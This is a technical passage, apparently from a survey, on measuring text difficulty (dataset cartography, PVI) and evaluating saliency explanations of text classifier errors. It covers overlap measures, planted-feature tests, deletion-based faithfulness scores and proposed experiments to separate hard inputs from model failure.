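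$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i) \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat{\mu}_i\big)^2}$$

Here x_i is the text, y_i its gold label, E the number of epochs and p_e the model's probability after epoch e. A text whose gold label gets probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 over five epochs has a confidence of 0.10 and a variability of 0.05. Swayamdipta and colleagues call such texts hard to learn, because the model consistently gives the gold label a low probability. A text with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 has a confidence of 0.50 and a variability of 0.29. They call it ambiguous, meaning only that the probability of the gold label fluctuates between epochs.

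Hard-to-learn texts often have wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect wrong labels from confidence scores and applied it to SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. Two of them relabelled 50 pairs that the classifier had flagged and 50 that it had not, without seeing the original labels. They judged 76 percent of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4 percent of the others. The remaining flagged pairs, about a quarter, had clear and correct labels but were still hard for the RoBERTa-large model to learn.

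Pointwise V-information, or PVI, measures how much a text helps a model to predict its gold label. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train one copy of a model on the texts and their labels, and another on the same labels with empty texts. The second copy can only learn how common each class is. The formula compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the gold label:

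$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Here g′ is the model given the text x, g is the model given no text, and y is the gold label. With four equally common news classes, g gives each label a probability of 0.25. If g′ gives the gold label 0.95, the PVI is 2 − 0.07, or about 1.9 bits, so the text helped the model considerably. If g′ gives it only 0.05, the PVI is 2 − 4.3, or about −2.3 bits, and the model would have done better using the class frequencies alone.

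Wrong labels can produce negative PVI values. "Cynthia chewed", labeled ungrammatical, was among the ten sentences with the lowest PVI in a grammar dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues think that label is probably a mistake, since "chew" doesn't need an object. On SNLI, one of the lowest scores went to a pair labeled as entailment, in which the premise describes a woman laughing and the hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing".

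The original method needs a separately trained model for each dataset. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts it to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

### A model's blind spots count as difficulty

PVI depends on the model by design. Ethayarajh and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted text. Encryption removes none of the information about the label, but a model that can't decrypt the text can't use that information, so the PVI falls. PVI is therefore a good measure of how difficult a text is for one type of model, but it can't show whether a misclassification is due to a hard input or a failure of the model.

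Pythia-1B classified the basketball story as World because of the repeated abbreviation "AFP". If the model gave Sports a probability of 0.05, the story would get a PVI of −2.3 bits and appear very difficult, although any reader would recognise the sport. An analyst who used this score to excuse the error would be treating the model's failure as evidence that the text was hard.

With balanced classes, using PVI to measure difficulty is almost completely circular. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the copy without the text gives each label a probability of about 0.5. A review's PVI is then 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of its gold-label probability. This is negative when that probability is below one half, which is also when a two-class classifier gets the review wrong. Every misclassified review would therefore have a negative PVI, whether its label was wrong, its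 wording was ambiguous or the model had missed an obvious complaint.

Scores from a different model are better, as long as the two models don't share the same weaknesses. The PVI scores of BERT-base, DistilBERT, BART-base and GPT-2 correlated with one another above 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement) on SNLI, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on the grammar dataset. High agreement could mean that some texts are inherently hard. It could also arise because these are similar small models from 2018 to 2020 that learnt from the same training examples, and DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT.

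The circularity can also hide label errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, argues that confident learning and similar methods work only if most of the labels are correct. The collection's categories were never properly defined, so the same labelling mistakes recurred in both the training and test data. A model trained on these labels learnt the mistakes and became confident in them, so its scores made the wrong labels look like easy, correct ones. The audit concludes that only human review could establish the error rate.

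### Do people and models find the same texts hard?

If models and people had trouble with the same texts, cheaper model-based scores could replace human readers. On SNLI, difficulty for models matches difficulty for people fairly closely. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that model confidence was strongly related to agreement among annotators, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that pairs with more human agreement had a higher PVI on average.

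In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) confirmed on 3,647 SNLI pairs that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 were less confident and less often correct when annotators disagreed more. Surface features such as length, rare words and complex grammar together explained less than 5 percent of the variation in human disagreement and less than 10 percent of the variation in difficulty for the models, so a long or complicated text isn't necessarily hard to classify.

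In the VariErr data, by contrast, the training-based scores had little or no correlation with the human scores. The pairs in that dataset were already contentious, so it lacks the easy cases that people and models would both get right. Misclassified texts are also a selected group, so a strong correlation over a whole dataset may not hold among them.

Studies of large language models also give mixed results, and none of them uses film reviews or news topics. Agreement is highest for broad categories of task or sentence. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven sentence structures by how well people and models understood them. Larger models' rankings were generally closer to the human ranking, and the correlation with it was 0.93 for OpenAI's o4-mini. *HUME* (2025) reported a correlation of 0.52 between human and model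 performance across 19 combinations of task and language. These results don't show whether people and models struggle with the same individual texts.

For individual texts, the agreement looks weaker. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) compared which passages were hard for one human translator and for four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The correlations between the translator and the models ranged from 0.11 to 0.14, and those between models from 0.15 to 0.22. Some of that gap could reflect the individual translator rather than people in general. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in word puzzles, where the correlation averaged 0.46 between models and ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 between each model and people. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the first was measured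 on whole puzzles and the second on single words. Still, both studies suggest that models share some difficulties that people don't have, so a text that several models get wrong isn't necessarily hard for a reader.

Models can also do well on texts that people find hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgements had been correct. Most models did better on puzzles that people found easier. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 47 percent of the puzzles with three correct judgements and 18 percent of those with none. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles with no correct judgements.

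A text may contain enough evidence for the right label even if people misclassify it. A word puzzle, for example, has a solution that anyone can verify once they see it, even if they couldn't find it themselves. A mixed film review has no such solution, and if careful readers still disagree after discussing it, a stronger model can't settle which label is right. The model might predict the recorded label more often, but it could do so by learning the habits of the people or software that assigned the labels.

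## Does a poor explanation of an error mean that the model used the wrong words?

Suppose ten careful readers call a review negative, matching its gold label, but a classifier predicts positive. The model has failed, and a developer who wants to repair it needs to know how. Lu and colleagues concluded from people's low accuracy that the model had not highlighted the words it needed for a correct prediction. This doesn't follow directly, because a model can rely on the words people would choose and still be wrong, and a saliency method can return poor words even when the model relied on better ones.

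### Right words, wrong answer

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare the salient parts of an input with the human rationale using three measures of overlap:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} \qquad \mathrm{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} \qquad \mathrm{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Three scores measure the overlap between the salient words and the words in the human rationale. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the rationale's words that are salient, and saliency coverage (SC) is the share of salient words that are in the rationale.

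An invented review reads, "Superb cast, but the script was flat and terribly slow." People mark "script", "flat", "terribly" and "slow" as reasons to call it negative, while a saliency method selects "superb", "cast" and "flat". Only "flat" is in both sets, and six words are in at least one, so the IoU is 1/6 (0.17), the GTC is 1/4 (0.25), and the SC is 1/3 (0.33).

Boggust and colleagues use these measures to sort wrong predictions into four patterns. The table shows which words might be salient in each pattern if a classifier labeled the ten-word review positive.

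| Pattern | Salient words | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confuser | script, flat, terribly, slow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insufficient subset | terribly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Distractor | superb, cast | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Context confusion | all ten words | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The real text examples are beer reviews. A recurrent network, an older type of model that reads a text word by word, predicted each reviewer's score for aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. Annotators had marked the sentences about aroma, and integrated gradients identified the salient words. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reviewer's score.

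In the confuser example, almost every word of the aroma sentence was salient, and the network predicted a strongly positive score. The sentence is positive, but the reviewer gave the aroma only 0.6. In the matching image example, a classifier called a vehicle a motor scooter and the dataset called it a moped. Boggust and colleagues argue that looking for this pattern is a quick way to find imprecise labels. In both examples the model seems to have used the same evidence as people, so training it to use different evidence would not help.

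A confuser doesn't always have a bad label. Another picture shows a pickup truck clearing snow. The label is "snowplow" and the model predicted "pickup", although it relied on the right part of the picture. A text classifier could also rely on "not" and "bad" but fail to combine them. That would still be a model failure, even though the model used the right words.

In the insufficient subset example, the words "vague" and "odor" were salient and the network predicted 0.3. The salient words left out the caramel malt and noble hops mentioned in the same sentence, which probably contributed to the reviewer's score of 0.6. In the context confusion example, the network relied on the aroma sentence but also on nearby words such as "impressive", and predicted 0.9 instead of 0.6.

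The distractor pattern best fits the idea that the model used the wrong words. The aroma sentence praises a sweet, malty smell, but the salient words were "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome" from elsewhere in the review. The network predicted a negative score, perhaps because it had learnt to judge the whole beer instead of its aroma. Even a distractor example can have a questionable label. In the image example, the classifier predicted "church" for a picture that was labelled "moped" but contains both.

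Boggust and colleagues found these patterns by repeatedly sorting and inspecting examples. They illustrate the patterns with individual cases and don't report how common each one is, so we can't tell from their work what share of errors are confusers or distractors. An error's pattern also depends on how many words count as salient. If a developer counts fewer words, GTC usually falls and SC rises, so a confuser can become an insufficient subset without any change in the model.

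The human rationale can also be flawed. A machine learning researcher who used the tool to explore beer reviews found some with incomplete or incorrect annotations. The researcher had never noticed any while skimming the same kind of data in an unsorted file. Low overlap is therefore a reason to recheck the annotations as well as the model.

Finally, Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that any mistakes in the saliency scores carry over to all three measures. Their text experiments partly guarded against this by adding words in order of saliency until the network reproduced its original prediction with 85 percent confidence from those words alone. The selected words were therefore enough to produce the error, but the network may have relied on others when given the full review.

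### Different methods, different words

Saliency methods other than LIME also disagree with each other. Lu and colleagues tested seven methods, and every pair shared between 28 and 58 percent of their top 40 words, except input times gradient and DeepLIFT, which matched closely. Integrated gradients, the method that helped people most, shared 30 to 40 percent with each of the others. Even the two ways of averaging attention shared only half of their top words.

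Some overlap would occur by chance. Two random selections of 40 words from a review of average length, about 234 words, would be expected to share 17 percent of their words. The expected overlap is higher for shorter reviews, so the lowest published figures may not be far above chance.

Low overlap doesn't prove that most of the methods are wrong. If 100 words in a long review each contributed a little, two methods could each pick 40 of them and share only 16, or 40 percent. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found this kind of redundancy in film reviews averaging 774 words. As they randomly removed words from the human rationales, the remaining words at first supported the predictions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, nearly as well. When they added a few of the removed words to the text outside the rationales, that text also began to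 support the prediction.

The disagreement still matters to anyone who diagnoses an error from a few words. On the misclassified news items, people did about twice as well with the top five words from integrated gradients as with the top five from all-layer attention. The model and the items were the same, so a developer who used only attention would judge the model's choice of words much more harshly.

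Lu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the attention result that the model's self-attention layers do not give high weights to the important words, and they suggest that errors may be less common when attention picks out useful words. This is a reasonable description of the average weights, but it explains the errors only if the average shows which words the classifier used. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and a single head that picked out the decisive word would barely affect an average over all 144.

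Agreement between methods wouldn't establish which words the model used either. Input times gradient and DeepLIFT picked mostly the same words, but they calculate similar quantities and may well make the same mistakes. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution scores with the effects of disabling or steering features inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on a sentiment task. They argue that agreement between attribution methods should not replace such causal tests. They also distinguish the strength of a feature's effect on the output from its direction, because a method can be accurate about one and not the other. Their experiment tested internal features rather than words, but a saliency map can have the same weakness.

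### Planting the words a model must use

Nobody knows in advance which words a classifier relies on in ordinary text. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by altering 12,000 beer reviews. They gave each review a positive or negative label at random, so the reviewers' opinions no longer helped to predict it. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. No model could do much better than chance without using the articles.

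The network read each review in both directions and combined the words through an attention layer. It was correct more than 97 percent of the time, so the articles should have received almost all the attention. They received 8.6 percent, only slightly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. A developer who looked at the attention weights would mostly see ordinary beer vocabulary and might conclude that the model was relying on descriptions of the beer.

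In another version, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review. One trained model attended only to these articles, but ten more training runs did not reproduce the pattern. Some runs gave more attention than expected by chance to articles in the other half, which were unrelated to the label. Every run again exceeded 97 percent accuracy, so models that performed equally well on the same task produced very different explanations.

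The network's design probably explains part of this. It passes information along the sentence, so its representation of "beer" can also reflect whether "a" or "the" came before it. High attention on "beer" may then correctly show which position the network used, but not which word the information came from. BERT also mixes information between words, so its attention weights can be misread in the same way.

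Zhou and colleagues got better results with models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. In the simple version of the task, these models selected the articles almost perfectly in all but one setting. In the half-and-half version, they often selected useless articles along with the useful ones, which would still make it harder for people to see which words the model had used.

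The researchers also tested gradient methods, LIME and SHAP on image classifiers. They assigned random labels to bird photographs and altered only those in the positive class, for example by adding a watermark. SHAP did best, but only 69 percent of its attribution fell on the altered area, which on average covered 40 percent of the picture. The methods usually did better when the evidence was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one.

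A text classifier can also base its decision on what is missing. It might call a review negative because the review contains no praise, and no highlighted word could show this. In one of Carton and colleagues' datasets, annotators had to mark personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, so the correct rationale for a harmless comment was an empty one. A saliency method that must return five words cannot give an empty rationale, even when the real reason for the decision is that something is missing.

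The models in these experiments classified almost every altered example correctly. Their high accuracy proves that they relied on the planted evidence overall, but it doesn't show which words caused any of the few mistakes. A saliency method that misses such obvious evidence is hard to trust on an error, but finding it doesn't guarantee that the method will explain an error correctly.

### Deleting the highlighted words

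On unaltered text, researchers often test an explanation by changing the input and observing the model. Carton and colleagues define sufficiency and comprehensiveness so that higher scores are better:

$$\mathrm{Suff} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_S)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Comp} = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\text{rest}})\big)$$

Here x is the full text, x_S contains only the highlighted words, x_rest contains only the others, and ŷ is the predicted label. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. They don't use the gold label, so they apply equally to correct and wrong predictions.

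Suppose the classifier gives the ten-word review an 82 percent chance of being positive, "superb cast" alone 80 percent, and the other eight words 25 percent. "Superb" and "cast" have a sufficiency of 0.98 and a comprehensiveness of 0.57. These scores are good evidence that the two words caused the prediction, even though people would reject them as a summary of the review. If both scores had been low, the developer would have reason to doubt the explanation before blaming the model.

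Lu and colleagues cite earlier results for BERT-base on IMDB, in which comprehensiveness was 0.32 for LIME, 0.28 for all-layer attention, 0.17 for integrated gradients and 0.04 for random words. LIME has an advantage in this test because it also works by deleting words. The strong result for attention is a reason not to assume that attention is as uninformative in BERT as in Zhou and colleagues' network.

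Deletion can miss an important word if another word supports the same prediction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that needs only one of two features. Whichever feature the tester removes first seems useless, because the other still produces the prediction. In a film review, deleting "dreadful" might have no measurable effect as long as "awful" remains.

The model's default answer can distort the scores as well. One of Carton and colleagues' classifiers predicted "no attack" even for an empty comment. An explanation with no words at all therefore seemed sufficient for a harmless comment, with a score of 0.97 in one example. To correct for this, they measure sufficiency relative to an empty text:

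$$\mathrm{NormSuff} = \frac{\mathrm{Suff}(S) - \mathrm{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \mathrm{Suff}(\varnothing)}$$

If the film classifier gave an empty review a 60 percent chance of being positive, an explanation with no words would have a sufficiency of 0.78. An explanation that kept the chance at 71 percent would have a high sufficiency of 0.89, but its corrected score would be 0.50, because it recovers only half of the difference in chance between an empty review and the full one.

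### Texts that nobody would write

Both tests give the model unnatural inputs. "Superb cast" isn't a normal film review, and the other eight words begin in the middle of a thought. If the model's confidence changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or the odd input.

An experiment on pictures shows how large this effect can be. In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained models to answer questions about computer-generated scenes, knowing which objects were relevant to each question. A standard model answered 71 percent of the questions correctly from the full pictures, but only 49 percent when the researchers hid everything except the relevant objects. A version that had seen pictures with random parts hidden during training answered 72 percent correctly from the full pictures and 74 percent from the relevant objects alone.

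The relevant objects clearly contained enough information to answer many more questions than the standard model got right, so most of that model's drop in accuracy probably came from the unfamiliar input. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of unfamiliar input, because the extra training may also have changed which objects the second model relied on.

Carton and colleagues ran a similar comparison on text. On E-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, RoBERTa's accuracy fell considerably when it saw only the words that people had marked. Its accuracy rose significantly after it had trained on texts reduced in the same way. Some of this improvement may have come from the number of words left, from which a model could partly infer the class, because annotators marked close to 40 percent of the words for entailment pairs and 16 percent for neutral pairs.

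*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone alters the input and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. A standard classifier trained only on complete texts doesn't meet the second condition, so by this definition a deletion test can't establish that its explanation is faithful.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that comprehensiveness remains limited for text generated by large language models, because a model can produce a plausible answer from memory even after the relevant sentence is removed. Low comprehensiveness therefore doesn't show that the explanation highlighted the wrong sentence.

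Some tests partially hide words according to their saliency scores instead of deleting them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds that this can be unfair when methods' average scores differ, because the model then receives different amounts of information. It adjusts the scores so that every method leaves the same expected amount visible.

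Researchers also use "faithfulness" for tests that measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes deletion tests from a check that the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Integrated gradients has a completeness property, so it passes that check whichever words it ranks highest.

### Good reasons can get bad scores

If models relied on the same words as people, human rationales should score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets, including two of film reviews, with four types of classifier, and the human rationales often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, their comprehensiveness was only between about 0.3 and 0.5. In five of the six datasets, their sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, although these simpler models were generally less accurate.

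Some of the low scores were due to the annotators. In one case, the model had to check a claim about when the album *No Way Out* was released, but the human rationale left out the title and had a sufficiency of 0.005. In another, a comment contained two insults but the annotator had marked only one. The unmarked insult was enough for the model to recognise an attack, so the comprehensiveness was 0.001.

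In other cases the human rationale was fine. One pair of sentences says that a man sits on a couch and that he is laying down on it. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which are all a person needs to see the contradiction. The sufficiency was 0.002, which Carton and colleagues attribute to the model not having learnt that the two words conflict. But the comprehensiveness was 0.999, so removing the same words eliminated almost all of the model's confidence. The two words were necessary for the prediction but not enough on their own, so a developer who ran only one of the tests would be misled.

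The scores also depended on when the researchers stopped training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after the first pass through the training data, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness sometimes kept changing considerably. A small difference between two explanation methods' scores could therefore disappear with slightly more training.

Tests that give human rationales low scores can still be useful, because they may correctly show that a model relies on something people wouldn't mention. But the low scores mean that neither agreement with people nor a single deletion score is enough to tell whether a model used the wrong words.

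### Looking inside the model

Another option is to look for the internal parts of the model that produce a prediction. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa to recognise biased news sentences. Experts had marked the biased words. They trained one version of each model on the labels alone, and trained the other to direct attention to the marked words as well.

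The researchers measured plausibility as the probability that a marked word receives a higher saliency score than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 0.5, and three attention-based methods averaged between 0.426 and 0.687. The researchers then masked the marked words and restored the original activity of the 30 attention heads that mattered most. Retention is the share of the original difference in predicted probability between biased and unbiased sentences that this step recovered.

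The table gives the plausibility of the best method for each model, its retention, and the original difference in probability.

| Model | Trained on | Best plausibility | Retention | Original difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | labels | 0.583 | 0.57 | 0.306 |
| BERT-base | labels and marked words | 0.566 | 0.57 | 0.120 |
| BERT-large | labels | 0.621 | 0.92 | 0.016 |
| BERT-large | labels and marked words | 0.535 | 0.41 | 0.063 |
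| RoBERTa-base | labels | 0.687 | 0.29 | 0.126 |
| RoBERTa-base | labels and marked words | 0.674 | 0.49 | 0.087 |
| RoBERTa-large | labels | 0.620 | 0.07 | 0.047 |
| RoBERTa-large | labels and marked words | 0.661 | 0.03 | 0.071 |

Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between plausibility and retention, and concluded that researchers should evaluate the two separately. The correlation calculated from these eight rows is about −0.3, but eight models are far too few to distinguish that from zero.

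The highest retention, 92 percent for BERT-large trained only on labels, is also the least convincing, because the 30 heads recovered that share of a difference of just 0.016. The readout hardly separated biased from unbiased sentences in the first place, although the classifier did well. The comparison between model sizes is also flawed, because 30 heads are about a fifth of the heads in a base model but only 8 percent of those in a large one.

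Retention measures whether a small group of heads carries the effect of the marked words. A model could spread this effect over hundreds of heads and still have an accurate saliency map. The study therefore shows that plausible explanations don't guarantee a compact internal mechanism, but it doesn't directly test whether the model used the highlighted words.

### When a poor explanation does predict an error

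Ying and colleagues studied more directly how explanations relate to errors. They collected 4 million predictions on questions about the computer-generated scenes. The test sets contained about 43,000 questions, so many different trained models must have answered each one. For every prediction, they measured how well the explanation's ranking of objects matched the objects known to be relevant. They also used sufficiency and comprehensiveness to divide the predictions into three groups by faithfulness.

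In the least faithful group, the plausibility of an explanation had essentially no relationship with whether the model was correct. In the most faithful group, the relationship was strong. The model had about a 90 percent chance of being correct when the explanation was as plausible as possible, compared with about 12.5 percent when it was as implausible as possible.

This supports a limited version of Lu and colleagues' inference. If an explanation is faithful, poor highlights can be a sign that the model relied on the wrong evidence. The 90 percent figure also means that about one prediction in ten was wrong even though the model seemed to have used the right objects.

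Ying and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be causal. The percentages come from the ends of fitted curves, where there may be few actual predictions. The faithfulness groups may also differ in other ways, because comprehensiveness can't exceed the model's original confidence and so tends to be higher for confident predictions.

Unlike film reviews and news items, the scenes were computer-generated, so each question had a definite answer and the relevant objects were known. A wrong answer was therefore nearly always the model's fault. A mixed review may have no definite answer, so even a faithful explanation that looks poor doesn't prove that the model was at fault.

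## Which tests can separate the two causes?

Lu and colleagues compared texts that BERT-base classified correctly with texts it misclassified. The groups differed in both difficulty and how well the model did, so comparing their average scores can't separate the two causes. A better test would hold either difficulty or model performance constant. Researchers could measure how much readers learn from the full text, give the same text to two models, compare predictions made with equal confidence, or change the words the model relies on.

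### Scaling by what the full text allows

With simple subtraction, a 5-point advantage over random words looks poor even if people who read the whole text would gain only 10 points. One correction, which is a proposal rather than an established measure, divides a method's advantage by the advantage of the full text:

$$A = \frac{S - R}{F - R}$$

S, R and F are people's accuracy with salient words, random words and the full text. A score of 0 means the salient words were no better than random ones, and a score of 1 means they were as good as the full text.

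Suppose that on correctly classified reviews people score 80 percent with salient words, 40 percent with random words and 95 percent with the full text. The scaled score is (80 − 40)/(95 − 40), or 0.73. On misclassified reviews they score 45, 40 and 50 percent, so the scaled score is (45 − 40)/(50 − 40), or 0.50. If it had stayed at 0.73, people would still have scored only 47 percent with the salient words. Nearly all of the drop from 80 to 45 percent is therefore due to the misclassified reviews being harder for people even with the full text. The plain advantage of salient over random words falls from 40 points to 5, which greatly exaggerates the failure to find useful words.

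If people had scored 90 percent with the full text of the misclassified reviews, the scaled score would be 5/50, or 0.10. That would point to model failure, because the reviews contained the evidence and the model's top words did not include it.

The score becomes unreliable when readers do hardly better with the full text than with random words. In the example with 45, 40 and 50 percent, the score would double to 1.0 if readers of the full text had recognised five fewer reviews out of 100. With 41 percent for the full text it would be 5, with 39 percent it would be −5, and with 40 percent it would be undefined. The same change of five reviews in the correctly classified group moves the score only from 0.73 to 0.80. With 100 texts, the difference between 50 and 40 percent has a margin of error of up to about 14 points, so the true difference, which is the score's denominator, might be zero.

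The AG News results show that this can happen with real data. Forty words cover most of a typical item, so accuracy at 40 words can stand in for accuracy with the full text. For the top five words from integrated gradients, the scaled score is 1.06 on correctly classified items and 4.1 on misclassified ones. A score of 4.1 makes no sense as a share of the available evidence. The score is this high because people recognised 50 percent of the misclassified items from five words but only about 24 percent from almost the whole text.

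It would be safer to publish all three accuracies and calculate the ratio only where the full text gives readers a clear advantage. Researchers could also avoid the ratio by testing only texts that at least nine in ten readers label correctly. Text difficulty would then be a weak explanation for a misclassification.

Mixed reviews remain a problem even with this correction. Most people who read such a review in full may choose its gold label, but people shown only its most important words might do no better than people shown random ones, because a list such as "superb", "gorgeous", "flat" and "watch" doesn't show how the reviewer weighed praise against criticism. The scaled score would then be zero even though the model had picked sensible words.

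Showing people whole sentences instead of isolated words might help. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth tested this with a language model, GPT-5-mini, in place of people. Given an open model's answer to one question about a passage, GPT-5-mini had to predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage. Across three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding the sentence that most influenced the first answer raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 points. Adding the most influential single token changed it by −1.1 to 0.6 points. Both explanations came from the same attribution method, so people's poor performance with isolated words doesn't prove that a model relied on poor evidence.

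### Giving the same text to two models

Comparing two models on the same text holds its wording and gold label constant. If one model classifies a review correctly and another gets it wrong, researchers could show each model's most salient words to different people. If the successful model's words lead people to the gold label and the other model's words don't, the text contained usable evidence that the second model seems not to have used. This experiment is also a proposal, but *Saliency Learning* (Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues, 2019) printed similar comparisons without crowd workers.

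They trained small convolutional networks to decide whether a sentence mentions an event, such as an attack or a divorce. The datasets already marked the words that express each event. One network learnt only from the labels, and the other also received a penalty during training whenever a marked word counted against the correct answer:

$$C = L + \lambda \sum_{i} \max\Big(0,\; -Z_i \sum_{j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{i,j}}\Big)$$

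C is the total that training minimizes, L is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. Z is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other, and the inner sum adds the gradients over the numbers in the word's embedding. A marked word with a total gradient of −0.3 adds 0.3λ to the penalty, while one with a positive total adds nothing.

Ghaeini and colleagues then compared the six most salient words from each network on 23 sentences that all mention an event.

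| Networks that found the event | Sentences | Saliency of the marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | In 7, the ordinary network mostly highlighted irrelevant words |
| Only the network with the extra penalty | 3 | The ordinary network missed the marked words |
| Only the ordinary network | 4 | The ordinary network missed the marked words in 3 and highlighted them in 1 |
| Neither | 5 | At least one network highlighted the marked words in every sentence |

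The networks disagreed on seven sentences. In four of them, the network that did not highlight the marked words also missed the event, which is the pattern the test is meant to detect. In "The state's execution record has often been criticized," for example, the ordinary network did not highlight "execution" and found no event, while the other network highlighted the word and answered correctly. In the other three sentences, the ordinary network found the event without highlighting the marked words. For example, it did not highlight "divorced" in a sentence where a woman says that she and her ex-husband are divorced, but it still answered correctly.

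An error shared by both networks doesn't prove that a text is hard. Of the five sentences that both got wrong, one reports that American aircraft bombed Iraqi tanks, which any reader would recognise as an event. Both networks gave "bombed" high saliency but still classified the sentence as containing no event. The gradients measured support for the correct answer, so they could show that "bombed" supported it, but not whether that support was enough to produce it. The networks also had the same design and training sentences, so they probably shared many weaknesses.

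The comparison favors the network with the extra penalty, because its training rewarded positive gradients on the marked words. On one dataset, 99 percent of the marked words had a positive gradient in this network, compared with 62 percent in the ordinary one. Also, 23 examples are too few to establish how common each pattern is.

Two models can also rely on different words without either being at fault. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets, most of them tables of numbers and categories. For cases on which all five models made the same prediction, the study compared SHAP's feature rankings between each pair of models. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, which the study counts as substantial disagreement. In another experiment, pairs of neural networks disagreed this much in 34.4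 percent of cases, compared with 10.0 percent for pairs of tree-based models and 6.7 percent for pairs of linear models.

If a successful and an unsuccessful text classifier highlight different words, part of the difference is probably ordinary variation between trained models. To measure that variation, researchers could train several copies of each model and compare the words highlighted by the copies that classify the text correctly. The difference between right and wrong models matters only if it is clearly larger than this variation. Thackshanaramana's reliability score, which averages the agreement between all pairs of models that make the same prediction, could help researchers choose suitable texts. A fifth model agreed with four others 89 percent of the time when their score for a case was above 0.7, but only 34 percent of the time when it was below 0.5.

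Swapping explanations between models is another useful check. Hong and Roth found that Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that was useful for any of the models. Likewise, people might recognise a text from a model's top words because the words themselves are informative, whichever model chose them.

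### Comparing predictions made with equal confidence

A model usually gives its answer a lower probability when a text is difficult. Researchers can therefore compare predictions with the same confidence and check whether those with poor explanations are wrong more often. If they are, the explanations help predict errors in a way that confidence alone doesn't, as we would expect if the model made some errors by relying on the wrong words.

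*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (Bitew, Almaw and colleagues, 2026) tried this on microscope images of blood. Six image classifiers voted on which species of malaria parasite, if any, each of 2,847 small image sections contained. Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP then each highlighted a quarter of the section. A method "supported" the prediction if its highlighted area overlapped enough with the area annotators had marked as the parasite.

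Accuracy was 73.8 percent when no method supported the prediction, 81.0 percent with one method, 84.4 percent with two and 89.5 percent with all three. The researchers then tested whether the number of supporting methods and the classifiers' confidence together detected errors better than confidence alone. On 683 sections from images held back from training, confidence alone distinguished correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.812. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen error, so 0.5 is chance. Adding the number of supporting methods raised it to 0.836, a modest gain of 0.024 (95 percent interval 0.008 to 0.041).

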